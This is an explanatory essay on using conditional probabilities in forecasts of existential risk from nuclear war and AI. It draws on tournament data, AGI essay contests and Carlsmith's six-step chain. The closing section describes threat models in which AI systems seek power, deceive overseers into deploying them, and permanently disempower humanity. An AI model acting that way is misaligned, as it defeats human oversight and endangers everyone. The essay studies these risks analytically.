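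Doubts about nuclear winter also affect which wars deserve attention. Some forecasters think even an exchange between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubt that a global war would. If the 150-warhead and 400-warhead wars in the invented table each had a 1% risk of extinction, those wars would contribute 0.35 percentage points to the average and the full exchange only 0.1. Someone who accepted those estimates would worry most about regional wars.

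### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest set of forecasts on these questions comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, selected for their unusually accurate short-term forecasts, and 80 experts. Some of the experts specialized in particular risks, such as AI or nuclear war, and others in existential risk in general.

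Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and participants debated the questions again and resubmitted their forecasts. They typically spent dozens of hours on the process. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay the winners, so for long-run questions the organisers also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts and rewarded those who came closest, a method they call reciprocal scoring.

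A "catastrophe" in the tournament was the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. The table gives the medians for 2100 from the Forecasting Research Institute and, for AI, from Rose Hadshar, who wrote up those forecasts with the institute. The last column is extinction divided by catastrophe:

| Cause and group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Implied risk of extinction given catastrophe |
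|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear, nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |

A fall to below 5,000 people would almost certainly involve the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, so "extinction and catastrophe" is effectively the same event as "extinction". Dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe therefore gives the probability of extinction given catastrophe, shown in the last column.

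Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. The implied conditional probabilities suggest they thought a nuclear catastrophe would nearly always leave survivors, while an AI catastrophe might well leave none. According to Hadshar, participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's survey gave median estimates of 5% both for superintelligent AI killing a billion people and for it causing extinction, as if the first would always lead to the second.

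The column also suggests where the two groups disagreed. On nuclear weapons, the experts' figure for catastrophe was twice the superforecasters', but their figure for extinction was more than seven times as high. Most of the disagreement was about what would follow a catastrophe, and the Forecasting Research Institute suspects that nuclear winter was the reason. On AI, the experts' figure for catastrophe was 5.6 times the superforecasters', but the implied conditionals were fairly close, so the groups disagreed mainly about whether a catastrophe would happen.

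The estimated risk of extinction is much lower if the premise is any deadly use of a nuclear weapon rather than a nuclear catastrophe. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030, a 0.5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by then, and a 0.001% chance of extinction by the same date. These figures imply that roughly one such use in eight would lead to a catastrophe, and that the risk of extinction is 1 in 500 given a catastrophe but only 1 in 4,000 given a use that kills more than 1,000 people.

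These ratios are only a rough guide, because the tournament didn't ask for the conditional probabilities, and the middle forecaster on one question may not be the middle forecaster on the other. Here is an invented example with three forecasters:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction given catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Ben | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Chloe | 20% | 1% | 5% |
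| Median | 5% | 0.5% | 5% |

The median for extinction divided by the median for catastrophe is 10%. But none of the three people gives a conditional estimate of 10%, and the median of their conditional estimates is 5%. To calculate the real conditionals, we would need each person's answers to both questions. The tournament groups were also small. Only 13 nuclear experts answered the long-run questions, and four answered the one about the use of a weapon by 2030.

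The ratio can also change a good deal with the choice of forecasters. Hadshar gives separate medians for the fifth of superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's forecasts. For AI, these were 1.82% for catastrophe, close to the figure for all superforecasters, and 0.088% for extinction. The implied probability of extinction given catastrophe is therefore about 5%, compared with 18% for all superforecasters. We can't assume that those 16 people were better judges of the distant future, because superforecasters scored well partly by predicting one another accurately, and many had been discussing forecasts together for years.

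People have trouble stating very small probabilities. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader noted that the public survey's estimates of extinction risk were a million times lower when the researchers asked for odds rather than percentages. One of the institute's employees, speaking for himself, said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but he expected it to be weaker among superforecasters and experts. Even a tenfold effect would probably reduce the extinction figures more than the catastrophe figures and so change the ratio between them.

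The participants also disagreed on how to estimate the chance of nuclear war. Some counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years, while most started from zero because neither bombing killed a tenth of humanity. With no events to count, some used the "rule of three". If something hasn't happened in *n* years, we can be about 95% confident that its yearly probability is below 3/*n*, assuming that the probability is the same every year. Over 77 years, this gives an upper limit of about 4% a year, which rules out very little. Others counted near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis and guessed how often each kind would end in war. One team noted that different starting points gave answers that differed by a factor of ten or more.

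Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two sides still disagreed after months of discussion, and suggest that participants may have searched for evidence to confirm what they already thought. The experts may not be typical of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes existential risk unusually seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025 and found that the groups did equally well, so we can't use short-run results to decide whom to believe. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Their forecasts date from October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so the AI figures in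 particular are out of date.

### Early and late AGI

The tournament's conditional estimates also change with the deadline. For superforecasters, the implied chance of extinction given a nuclear catastrophe is 0.2% for 2030, 0.5% for 2050 and 1.9% for 2100. For AI, the figures for the same years are 1%, 4% and 18%. Perhaps they expected weapons and AI systems to become more dangerous, or perhaps the figures for early extinction were too small for anyone to judge well. An extinction can also fall under a later deadline than the catastrophe that caused it. If a catastrophe happens in 2049 and the last survivors die ten years later, the catastrophe counts towards the 2050 total, but the extinction counts only towards the 2100 total.

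"AGI by 2070" is a premise with the same problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2040, with a 20% risk of existential catastrophe if it does. There is another 30% chance that it arrives between 2040 and 2070, when the risk would be 5% because people have had longer to prepare. The risk given AGI by 2070 is then:

P(C | A) = (0.50 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.05) / 0.80 = 0.115 / 0.80 ≈ 14.4%

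The 14.4% estimate is too low for anyone preparing for AGI in the 2030s and nearly three times too high for anyone who expects it in the 2050s.

Because the conditional risk is an average over early and late arrival, it can change even when nobody has learned anything about safety. If 2040 passes without AGI, only the later arrivals remain and the conditional risk drops from 14.4% to 5%. If instead rapid progress convinces the forecaster that early arrival is 70% likely and late arrival 10%, AGI by 2070 is still 80% likely, but the conditional risk rises to (0.70 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.05) / 0.80, or about 18.1%. A reader who checked only the forecaster's probability of AGI by 2070 would not see why the risk had changed.

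Late AGI might equally be more dangerous than early AGI. By 2060 computing power could be so cheap that hundreds of groups could build AGI, and a government would find it hard to supervise them all. Separating early from late AGI is useful in either case, and even more useful when the premise has no deadline. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which cites the survey, gives the premise as the development of AI that can outperform humans at all tasks. That premise covers such an AI whether it is developed in 2030 or 2200.

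After the tournament, the organisers put some conditional questions about AGI to the participants. Hadshar compares the answers with what the same people had said about extinction from AI without any premise:

| Premise and deadline for extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| No premise, extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| AGI by 2070, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| AGI by 2070, extinction by 2200 | 3% | 7% |
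| Transformative AI by 2070, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 3% |
| Transformative AI by 2070, extinction by 2200 | 3% | 5% |

The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world to a comparable degree. It defined "transformative AI" as AI that makes the world economy more than 15% larger in some year than in any previous year. Superforecasters gave the same estimates under both premises, but the experts' median for 2100 was half as high under the transformative AI premise. One possible reason is that requiring an economic boom excludes some of the worst futures, such as those where an AI escapes human control soon after someone builds it and the economy never grows that much.

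The extra century matters because AGI that arrived in 2069 would have only 31 years to cause extinction by 2100. With the later deadline, the superforecasters' figure tripled, while the experts' figure hardly changed. This would make sense if the experts expected AGI to arrive early or to cause harm quickly.

Hadshar concludes that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI, from 0.225% to 1%, when they assumed AGI by 2070. But the question she quotes was about "the probability of human extinction" and didn't name AI as the cause. In the main tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from all causes was also 1%. Some of the increase may therefore come from including other causes of extinction, and we can't tell how much.

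### Learning that something happens and making it happen

The difference between learning that a premise is true and making it true matters most when a government is choosing a policy. People often look for help with such choices from conditional prediction markets, which are a real version of the bet that is void if its premise is false. Suppose traders can buy a contract that pays $1 if a nuclear war breaks out by 2050, and they get their money back unless the great powers first sign a treaty banning AGI. The price is roughly the market's probability of war given the treaty. The difference between this price and the price in a second market, which is void if the powers do sign, may not be the effect of the treaty, because it also reflects what traders would learn from the signing.

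An invented example shows what can go wrong. In 80% of futures AI development is calm, and in 20% a series of serious accidents has alarmed everybody. Governments are much more likely to sign a treaty when they are alarmed, and those are also the futures in which the risk is highest:

| | Calm (80% of futures) | Alarmed (20% of futures) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a treaty | 10% | 80% |
| Risk of catastrophe with a treaty | 2% | 15% |
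| Risk of catastrophe without one | 4% | 30% |

The treaty roughly halves the risk of catastrophe in both calm and alarmed futures. Of 1,000 futures, 800 are calm and 200 are alarmed. Governments sign the treaty in 80 of the calm futures and 160 of the alarmed ones. Catastrophe follows in 25.6 of the 240 futures with a treaty (10.7%) and in 40.8 of the 760 without one (5.4%). A trader who knew all this would use those percentages as the risk with and without a treaty. A minister who mistook the difference between them for the treaty's effect would vote against it.

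The minister should ask what would happen if governments signed in every future, calm or alarmed. The answer is 0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 15%, or 4.6%. If they never signed, the risk would be 0.80 × 4% + 0.20 × 30%, or 9.2%. People who study causation write the first of these as P(C | do(A)), where "do" marks something brought about from outside. With W for the kind of future, calm or alarmed, the two readings differ only in their weights:

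Learning that A is true: P(C | A) = sum over W of P(W | A) × P(C | A and W)
Making A true: P(C | do(A)) = sum over W of P(W) × P(C | A and W)

News of a treaty makes an alarmed future more likely, so the first line uses the revised probabilities of W. Imposing a treaty doesn't make the accidents more likely to have happened, so the second line uses the original ones. The second line is correct only if W includes everything that affects both the signing and the risk. In practice nobody can list all of those things, which is the main difficulty with inferring a policy's effect from conditional forecasts.

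A forecaster can estimate the effect of an AGI treaty by imagining that governments decided by lottery whether to adopt it, because the treaty would then be no evidence about anything else. Researchers can also ask forecasters about a policy's effect directly. Williams and colleagues asked their participants how much particular policies would change the probability of a nuclear catastrophe. This is the right question for a policymaker, but it leaves the forecaster to work out what else would have been different.

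Small changes of wording can switch a question between learning that something is true and making it true. In *The Precipice*, Ord asks how much existential risk would disappear "if you knew that the great powers would not go to war" over the next century. His answer is about a tenth of the total, which Aird works out as 1.7 percentage points. But learning that there will be no war would also suggest that the powers were getting on well, and perhaps cooperating on AI, so peace alone might remove less than a tenth. On climate change, Ord told an interviewer to imagine that we could "make it so that climate change wasn't an issue". This is an intervention, and he said it would reduce tensions between countries and let people who now work on the climate work on something else. He guessed that it would reduce the risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. Because the two questions differ in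 this way, dividing one answer by the other would not be a fair measure of how much worse war is than climate change.

The same distinction applies to the remaining branch, the futures without AGI. The risk in that branch is 1% in the running example, but AGI could fail to arrive for several reasons. It may prove technically infeasible, governments may ban it, or a terrible war may end the research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that a ban would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that infeasibility accounts for 75% of the branch and a ban for 20%, each with a 0.5% risk, and that war accounts for the other 5%, with a 10.5% risk. The average risk is then 1%, and more than half of it comes from the futures with a war.

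The 0.5% risk under a ban may not last either. Unlike a world where AGI is infeasible, a ban has to be enforced, because companies may still know how to build AGI. A government could cheat, or the agreement could collapse in 2071. On the other hand, the cooperation behind the ban might help prevent other disasters. A government considering whether to sign needs an estimate of the risk under a ban that it helps bring about, including the chance that the ban fails, rather than an average over all futures without AGI.

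## Converting a conditional figure into an unconditional one

Turning a conditional estimate into an overall risk takes only the law of total probability and a minute of arithmetic. Most mistakes happen before the arithmetic, when people pick numbers that refer to slightly different things. The steps, in order, are:

1. Match the outcomes. The conditional estimate and the total we want must be about the same event, from the same causes.
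2. Match the windows, both for the premise and for the catastrophe.
3. Find a probability for the premise as its author worded it, including the author's definition of AGI.
4. Multiply the conditional estimate by that probability.
5. Add the risk in the remaining branch, weighted by the probability that the premise is false.

Two essay contests are good for practising this conversion. Their organisers asked for the risk of catastrophe given AGI by 2070 and published some of their own probabilities, but neither published an overall risk.

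### Two contests about AGI by 2070

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for essays that changed its views on AI. Nick Beckstead, who worked there, published the probability estimates that entrants had to change. He said the estimates were his own and might not represent the views of the rest of the team.

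| Proposition | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 prize for moving it to | $1.5 million prize for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from loss of control, given AGI by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

The first proposition was that if someone develops AGI by 2070, people will lose control of it, and humanity will die out or "drastically curtail its future potential" as a result. Beckstead defined AGI as AI that can do any job a person can for $25 an hour or less, or that changes the world as much as such AI would. The follow-up survey to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a similar definition.

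FTX filed for bankruptcy before the contest closed, the Future Fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would probably never be paid. Open Philanthropy (2023), a large grantmaker, then ran a successor contest with $225,000 in prizes. It asked how likely humanity is to suffer "an existential catastrophe due to loss of control over an AGI system", again conditional on AGI by 2070. AGI here meant roughly AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at about human cost or less.

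Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest drew 135 entries, according to *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023). Open Philanthropy set no thresholds for winning. An essay could win by changing a judge's central estimate or the shape of the judge's probability distribution, or by clarifying a concept. The judges were anonymous employees whose probabilities of catastrophe given AGI by 2070 ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Their probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the institute's 2022 tournament, which Open Philanthropy called the best recent challenge to its own views on AI.

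### Matching the outcome and the window

Beckstead's 15% covers extinction and other existential catastrophes, but only those that follow from losing control of AGI. In the same announcement he also warned that a few people with the best AI could seize massive power and misuse it, but he gave no probability for that. So we can convert the 15% into an unconditional risk from loss of control, but not from AI as a whole.

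Small changes in how the outcome is defined can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, a prize-winning entry in the second contest, used comparisons with past events to estimate the probability of extinction caused by AGI by 2070 and of AGI gaining control of the resources that humans now control. His average estimate was about 0.03% to 4% for extinction and about 16% to 26% for control of resources, depending on how he combined the comparisons. Using the extinction figure as the risk of an AI takeover would therefore understate that risk by a factor of at least four.

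Both contests require AGI to arrive by 2070 but set no deadline for the catastrophe. An AGI built in 2065 that escapes control in 2110 would count. The 15% therefore overstates the risk of catastrophe by 2070, and to correct it we would have to guess how much of the risk falls after that date.

### Multiplying by the probability of AGI

Beckstead gave probabilities for AGI by 2043 and by 2100, but the premise is AGI by 2070. Hadshar filled the gap by assuming that the probability rises in a straight line between the two dates. The years from 2043 to 2070 are 27 of the 57, so:

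P(AGI by 2070) = 0.20 + (27/57) × 0.40 ≈ 0.39
P(AGI by 2070 and catastrophe) = 0.39 × 0.15 ≈ 0.058

With the straight line, the answer is 5.8%. We can check that line against Beckstead's description of his beliefs. He said that his probability for each year declined gradually up to 2100, with years near the start of the period about twice as likely as years near the end of the century. A curve of that shape that reaches 60% by 2100 gives 19% by 2043, very close to his 20%, and 41% by 2070. The product is then 6.2%, so the method of interpolation makes little difference here.

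One reader asked Beckstead whether his dates assumed that no war, new law or deliberate pause would seriously slow AI down. If they did, they are themselves conditional estimates, and 39% is too high. Hadshar lists the result, 5.8%, in a table of extinction risks with the date 2070, but the figure includes catastrophes that leave people alive and some that happen after 2070.

Hadshar also converts the lower prize thresholds into an unconditional estimate of 1.4%. This combines a 7% conditional risk with halved probabilities of AGI, so an entrant would have had to win all three of the lower $500,000 prizes to bring Beckstead's estimate down that far. Winning only the prize for the conditional risk would have left his estimate at 0.39 × 0.07, or 2.7%.

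We can't do the same for Open Philanthropy's judges, who published no probability for AGI by 2070. We also don't know whether the judge who gave 50% for catastrophe conditional on AGI is the one who gave 45% for AGI by 2043. But AGI by 2070 is at least as likely as AGI by 2043, so every judge should put "AGI by 2070 and catastrophe" at 0.5% or more, which is the product of the judges' lowest figures for AGI by 2043 (0.10) and for catastrophe (0.05). No judge should put it above 50%, the highest figure for catastrophe.

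### Adding the remaining branch

People often multiply the conditional estimate by the probability of its condition and stop there, which assumes that the outcome can't happen if the condition isn't met. Sometimes this is true by definition. For example, "loss of control of AGI by 2070" can't happen unless somebody builds AGI by 2070. Under Beckstead's definition, AI can't cause an existential catastrophe without AGI, because any AI that causes extinction or drastically limits humanity's potential counts as AGI, whatever its economic effects.

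If the outcome has no deadline, the remaining branch includes AGI that arrives in 2071 or later. Beckstead thought there was a 60% chance of AGI by 2100. If late AGI is as dangerous as early AGI, which it may not be, the risk from AGI built by 2100 is 0.60 × 0.15, or 9%. More than a third of that risk comes from AGI built in the thirty years after 2070, and AGI built after 2100 would add more.

To estimate the risk from all causes, we also have to change the number for the AGI branch, because pandemics and nuclear weapons could still cause a catastrophe if AGI is developed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that other causes raise the risk in the AGI branch from 15% to 17%, and that the risk without AGI by 2070 is 3%. The total is then 0.39 × 0.17 + 0.61 × 0.03, or about 8.5%.

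Often we know nothing about the remaining branch. We can still set limits, because the risk there can't be lower than 0% or higher than 100%:

lowest total = P(A) × P(C | A)
highest total = P(A) × P(C | A) + P(not A)

If the risk given AGI is 15% and the chance of AGI is, for illustration, 80%, the total risk is at least 12% (0.80 × 0.15) and at most 32% (12% + 20%). The difference between these limits always equals the probability that the premise is false. With Beckstead's 39% for AGI by 2070, the total could be anywhere from 6% to 67%, too wide a range to be of much use.

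Nobody thinks a world without AGI is certain to end in catastrophe, so even a crude guess about the risk in that world narrows the range considerably. If we are confident that this risk is no more than 5%, the range in the first example shrinks from 12–32% to 12–13%. If we are confident only that a world without AGI is no more dangerous than a world with it, the range is 12–15%.

### Going the other way by dividing

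Sometimes we have an overall risk and want the conditional one. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in Open Philanthropy's contest, needed the probability of an AI catastrophe given AGI by 2070. It started from two forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from volunteers. In May 2023 these gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period by 2100, and a 46% chance that, if such a catastrophe happened, an AI failure would be the cause. The entry multiplied them to get 17%, then divided by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070, based on a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra:

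0.38 × 0.46 ≈ 0.17
0.17 / 0.65 ≈ 0.26

The entry then applied a tree of scenarios to the 26%. The scenarios varied in how intense competition was, how fast AI improved, how many powerful AI systems there were and whether those systems tried to do what their operators wanted. The entry attributed 35% of AI catastrophes to loss of control and 65% to other causes, such as people using an obedient AGI to make a pandemic or fight a nuclear war. It judged most of the loss-of-control catastrophes to be permanent, and about a third of the others. Its final estimates for existential catastrophe given AGI by 2070 were 5.7% from loss of control and 6.0% from everything else. If these estimates are roughly right, a figure for loss of control covers about half of the existential risk from AGI.

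The division needs care. By definition, P(C | A) is P(A and C) divided by P(A), and the entry put P(C) where P(A and C) belongs. These are equal only if the catastrophe can't happen without the premise. Otherwise, we have to take the remaining branch out first:

P(C | A) = (P(C) − P(not A) × P(C | not A)) / P(A)

An AI catastrophe by 2100 could easily happen without AGI by 2070. AGI might arrive in 2080, or a much less capable system might start a war by misreading radar data. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 10% in futures where AGI hasn't arrived by 2070. Those futures would account for 3.5 of the 17 percentage points, and the conditional risk would be 13.5/65, or 21% rather than 26%. The 26% figure may also be too high because the entry gives Cotra's figure as *more* than 65%, and dividing by a larger number gives a smaller result. However, it could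 be too low because the Metaculus forecasts stop at 2100 and so omit later catastrophes that the contest's question would count.

The two numbers should also come from the same person, or at least from people with similar beliefs. If the Metaculus forecasters thought AGI by 2070 was 90% likely, their 17% implies a conditional risk of about 19%. Someone who gives AGI only a 10% chance by 2070 could divide the same 17% by 10% and get 170%. An answer above 100% shows that the numbers don't belong together, but a plausible answer such as 26% can result from the same mistake.

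The outcomes also don't match. The Metaculus question was about an "artificial intelligence failure-mode", and separate categories covered nuclear war and biological risks. If terrorists designed a virus using an AI that did exactly what they asked, a forecaster might well have classed the catastrophe as biological. Yet the entry assigns nearly two-thirds of its 26% to catastrophes in which people stay in control of the AI. If Metaculus forecasters mostly counted those under other categories, the share for loss of control should be well above 35%.

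The entry also makes a mistake when it checks its result. It calls its total of 11.7%, which assumes AGI by 2070, similar to an unconditional Metaculus figure of 12%. It gets the 12% by multiplying the 17% by 68%, the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people. Dividing the 12% by 65%, as the entry did before, gives a conditional figure of about 18%, so the two estimates are a good deal further apart than they look. These mistakes matter to anyone who wants to use the 5.7%, but they don't affect the claim that loss of control and other causes are about equally important, because changing the 26% would raise or lower both by the same proportion.

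Division works better in a comment on Beckstead's announcement. In May 2022 Joe Carlsmith had raised his estimate of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 from about 5% to more than 10%. The commenter divided this by Carlsmith's 65% chance that it would be possible and affordable by 2070 to build the kind of AI that worried him, and got more than 15%. Dividing makes sense here because this catastrophe can't happen without such AI, and both numbers are Carlsmith's and run to 2070. However, the 65% dates from his original estimate. If he had also become more confident that the technology would arrive, the conditional risk would have risen by less than the commenter thought.

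### AGI dates in 2026

Beckstead's probability of AGI by 2070 is four years old, and we can replace it while keeping his 15%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of its standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. To count as AGI, a system had to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

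The experts' median for the first question was 80%. Assuming it happened, their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. If we treat the experts' medians as the beliefs of one person, we can multiply:

| By | Probability, given agreement before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
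| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

This imaginary expert's overall probability of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.50/0.80, or 62.5%. On a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures, that happens in about 2057 rather than 2050. A newspaper that reported "experts expect AGI by 2050" would have dropped the premise and given a date about seven years too early.

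With a real panel, multiplying the medians from separate questions is unreliable, just as dividing the tournament's medians was. For example, three experts might put the probability of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 40%. Given that it happens, they put the chance that it comes by 2050 at 20%, 90% and 50% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives probabilities of AGI by 2050 of 19%, 72% and 20%, and their median is 20%. Multiplying the medians would be exact if the experts ranked in the same order on both questions, so that whoever was most confident in AGI also expected it soonest. That is plausible, since both answers depend on how impressed someone is by recent progress.

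The institute's question is also about what panelists will agree on, which is not quite the same as whether AGI exists, since they might take years to agree. In an earlier report on the panel, the institute blurred a similar distinction by presenting forecasts of the share of panelists who would choose each scenario as if they were the probabilities of the scenarios. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* describes the mistake, and the institute has since changed the wording. Existential risk raises a further problem, because if an AGI killed everyone soon after it was built, the panel would never vote, whereas Beckstead's definition counts that case as AGI.

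With those reservations, the panel's figures of 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100 give a rough probability for AGI by 2070. It must be between the two, and a straight line from 2065 to 2100 gives 63%. Beckstead's 15% then becomes an overall risk of about 9% instead of 6%, even though the 15% itself hasn't changed.

Other people expect AGI much sooner. In 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts from five kinds of expert, AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, and every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. The review doesn't regard any of the forecasts as especially reliable. Somebody at the fast end might put AGI by 2070 at 95%, an invented figure that leaves some room for a ban, a war or an unexpected obstacle. The table shows what happens to the total as AGI becomes more likely, with the risk given AGI held at 15%:

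| Probability of AGI by 2070 | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| 39% (Beckstead, 2022) | 6% | 67% |
| 63% (LEAP experts, 2026) | 9% | 46% |
| 80% (illustration) | 12% | 32% |
| 95% (invented fast forecast) | 14% | 19% |
| 100% | 15% | 15% |

Both limits approach 15% as AGI becomes more certain. The conditional risk exceeds the total by P(not A) × (P(C | A) − P(C | not A)). If the risk without AGI is 1%, the total is 8.5 percentage points below 15% when AGI has a 39% chance, but only 0.7 points below when it has a 95% chance. For people who are nearly certain that AGI is coming, further work on the date is useful mainly because evidence for earlier arrival might change the 15%, which is an average over possible arrival dates.

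## Building an estimate from a chain of steps

Beckstead's 15% is a single judgement, so a reader who thinks it is too high can't tell which part of the reasoning to dispute. A chain multiplies the probabilities of successive steps, so the reader can dispute a particular step. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used six steps and got about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. He worked at Open Philanthropy at the time but gives the numbers as his own.

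### Choosing and wording the steps

The easiest way to build the chain is to start from the catastrophe and work backwards, asking at each point what must already have gone wrong. A useful step is one that the author is unsure about and that raises a different question from the steps next to it. Carlsmith's first step is about technology, his second about economic incentives, his third about engineering and his fifth largely about how people would respond to a crisis. How finely to divide the story is a matter of judgement, and he says only that his premises split his uncertainty into "chunks" that feel about right. Some critics think long chains give estimates that are too low. He replies that someone who makes a forecast in one go can overlook how many separate things have to happen.

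We estimate each step after the first by assuming that all the earlier steps are true. For the fourth, we have to imagine learning that the first three are true and adjust our other beliefs to fit. This can change the estimate a good deal. Most people would give a low probability if asked, with no other context, whether AI systems will do a trillion dollars of damage by seizing power. But if we already know that companies badly want to build such systems, and that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look safe, then somebody will probably deploy a dangerous one, which makes the damage more likely.

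Each step also needs a time window and, if possible, a threshold that someone could check. All six of Carlsmith's premises have to come true by 2070, a date he chose because he and many of his readers should live to see it. However, he doesn't think his wording is precise enough for a prediction market.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The chain is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion (advanced capability). They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives (agentic planning). Their plans account reasonably accurately for what they would gain from power over people and the world (strategic awareness). Carlsmith worries that a system with faulty objectives might try to get and keep power, because power helps with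 almost any objective.

The last column of the table shows how many of 1,000 equally likely futures are still in the chain after each step:

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier premises | Futures left |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 650 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 520 |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 208 |
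| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 135 |
| 5. This grows until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity | 40% | 54 |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 51 |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The 65% for the first premise is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress. He drew on research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion, but he doesn't defend the number and invites readers to substitute their own.

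He gives the second premise 80% because he thinks planning and strategic awareness will be necessary, or at least very helpful, for many of the jobs people want AI to do. They might also emerge as AI becomes more sophisticated, even if nobody wants them. The other 20% is mostly the chance that collections of specialised tools will do those jobs just as well. "Incentives" is meant broadly here. If people want tables, and the cheapest tables to make are flammable, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though every buyer would prefer a fireproof one.

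He is unsure about both sides of the comparison in the third premise. He expects it to be very difficult to build an APS system that would never seek power in any circumstances, especially if developers keep selecting systems by their behaviour without directly controlling their objectives. But the premise concerns only the circumstances a system will meet. Developers may be able to limit those, or limit what the system can do, and training hard against any power-seeking they observe might help a lot. It is also unclear whether the dangerous systems would look attractive. A system could pretend to be better behaved than it is, but it would have to care about being deployed and fool people who are watching for such deception. On the other hand, its owners might overestimate their control over a very profitable system, or knowingly take the risk because a competitor would. He puts the premise's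 probability at 40%.

The $1 trillion of damage in the fourth premise is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith gives a 35% chance of avoiding that much damage because smaller accidents would probably come first and serve as warnings, the systems might be too limited to do so much harm, and everyone involved would have strong reasons to avoid a mistake on that scale. He puts the chance of the damage occurring as high as 65% because many companies and governments will be involved, some of them careless, and because he is pessimistic about international coordination.

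An AI failure that causes $1 trillion of damage is still far less severe than one that disempowers nearly everyone. To gain that much power, an AI would need computing resources, money and control over factories or workers, and people would be trying to stop it. Each serious failure might lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. These corrections could fail if AI improves very fast, if safe systems cost more or do less than risky ones, or if misaligned systems behave well for years before they start to misbehave. Carlsmith gives a 40% probability to his fifth premise, that such failures would grow into the disempowerment of nearly everyone.

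He admits that he hasn't thought much about the sixth step. He leaves a 5% chance that it is false, since AI systems might make something good of the future without us, perhaps because all sufficiently intelligent minds come to want similar things. He doubts that they would come to want those things just because they are right.

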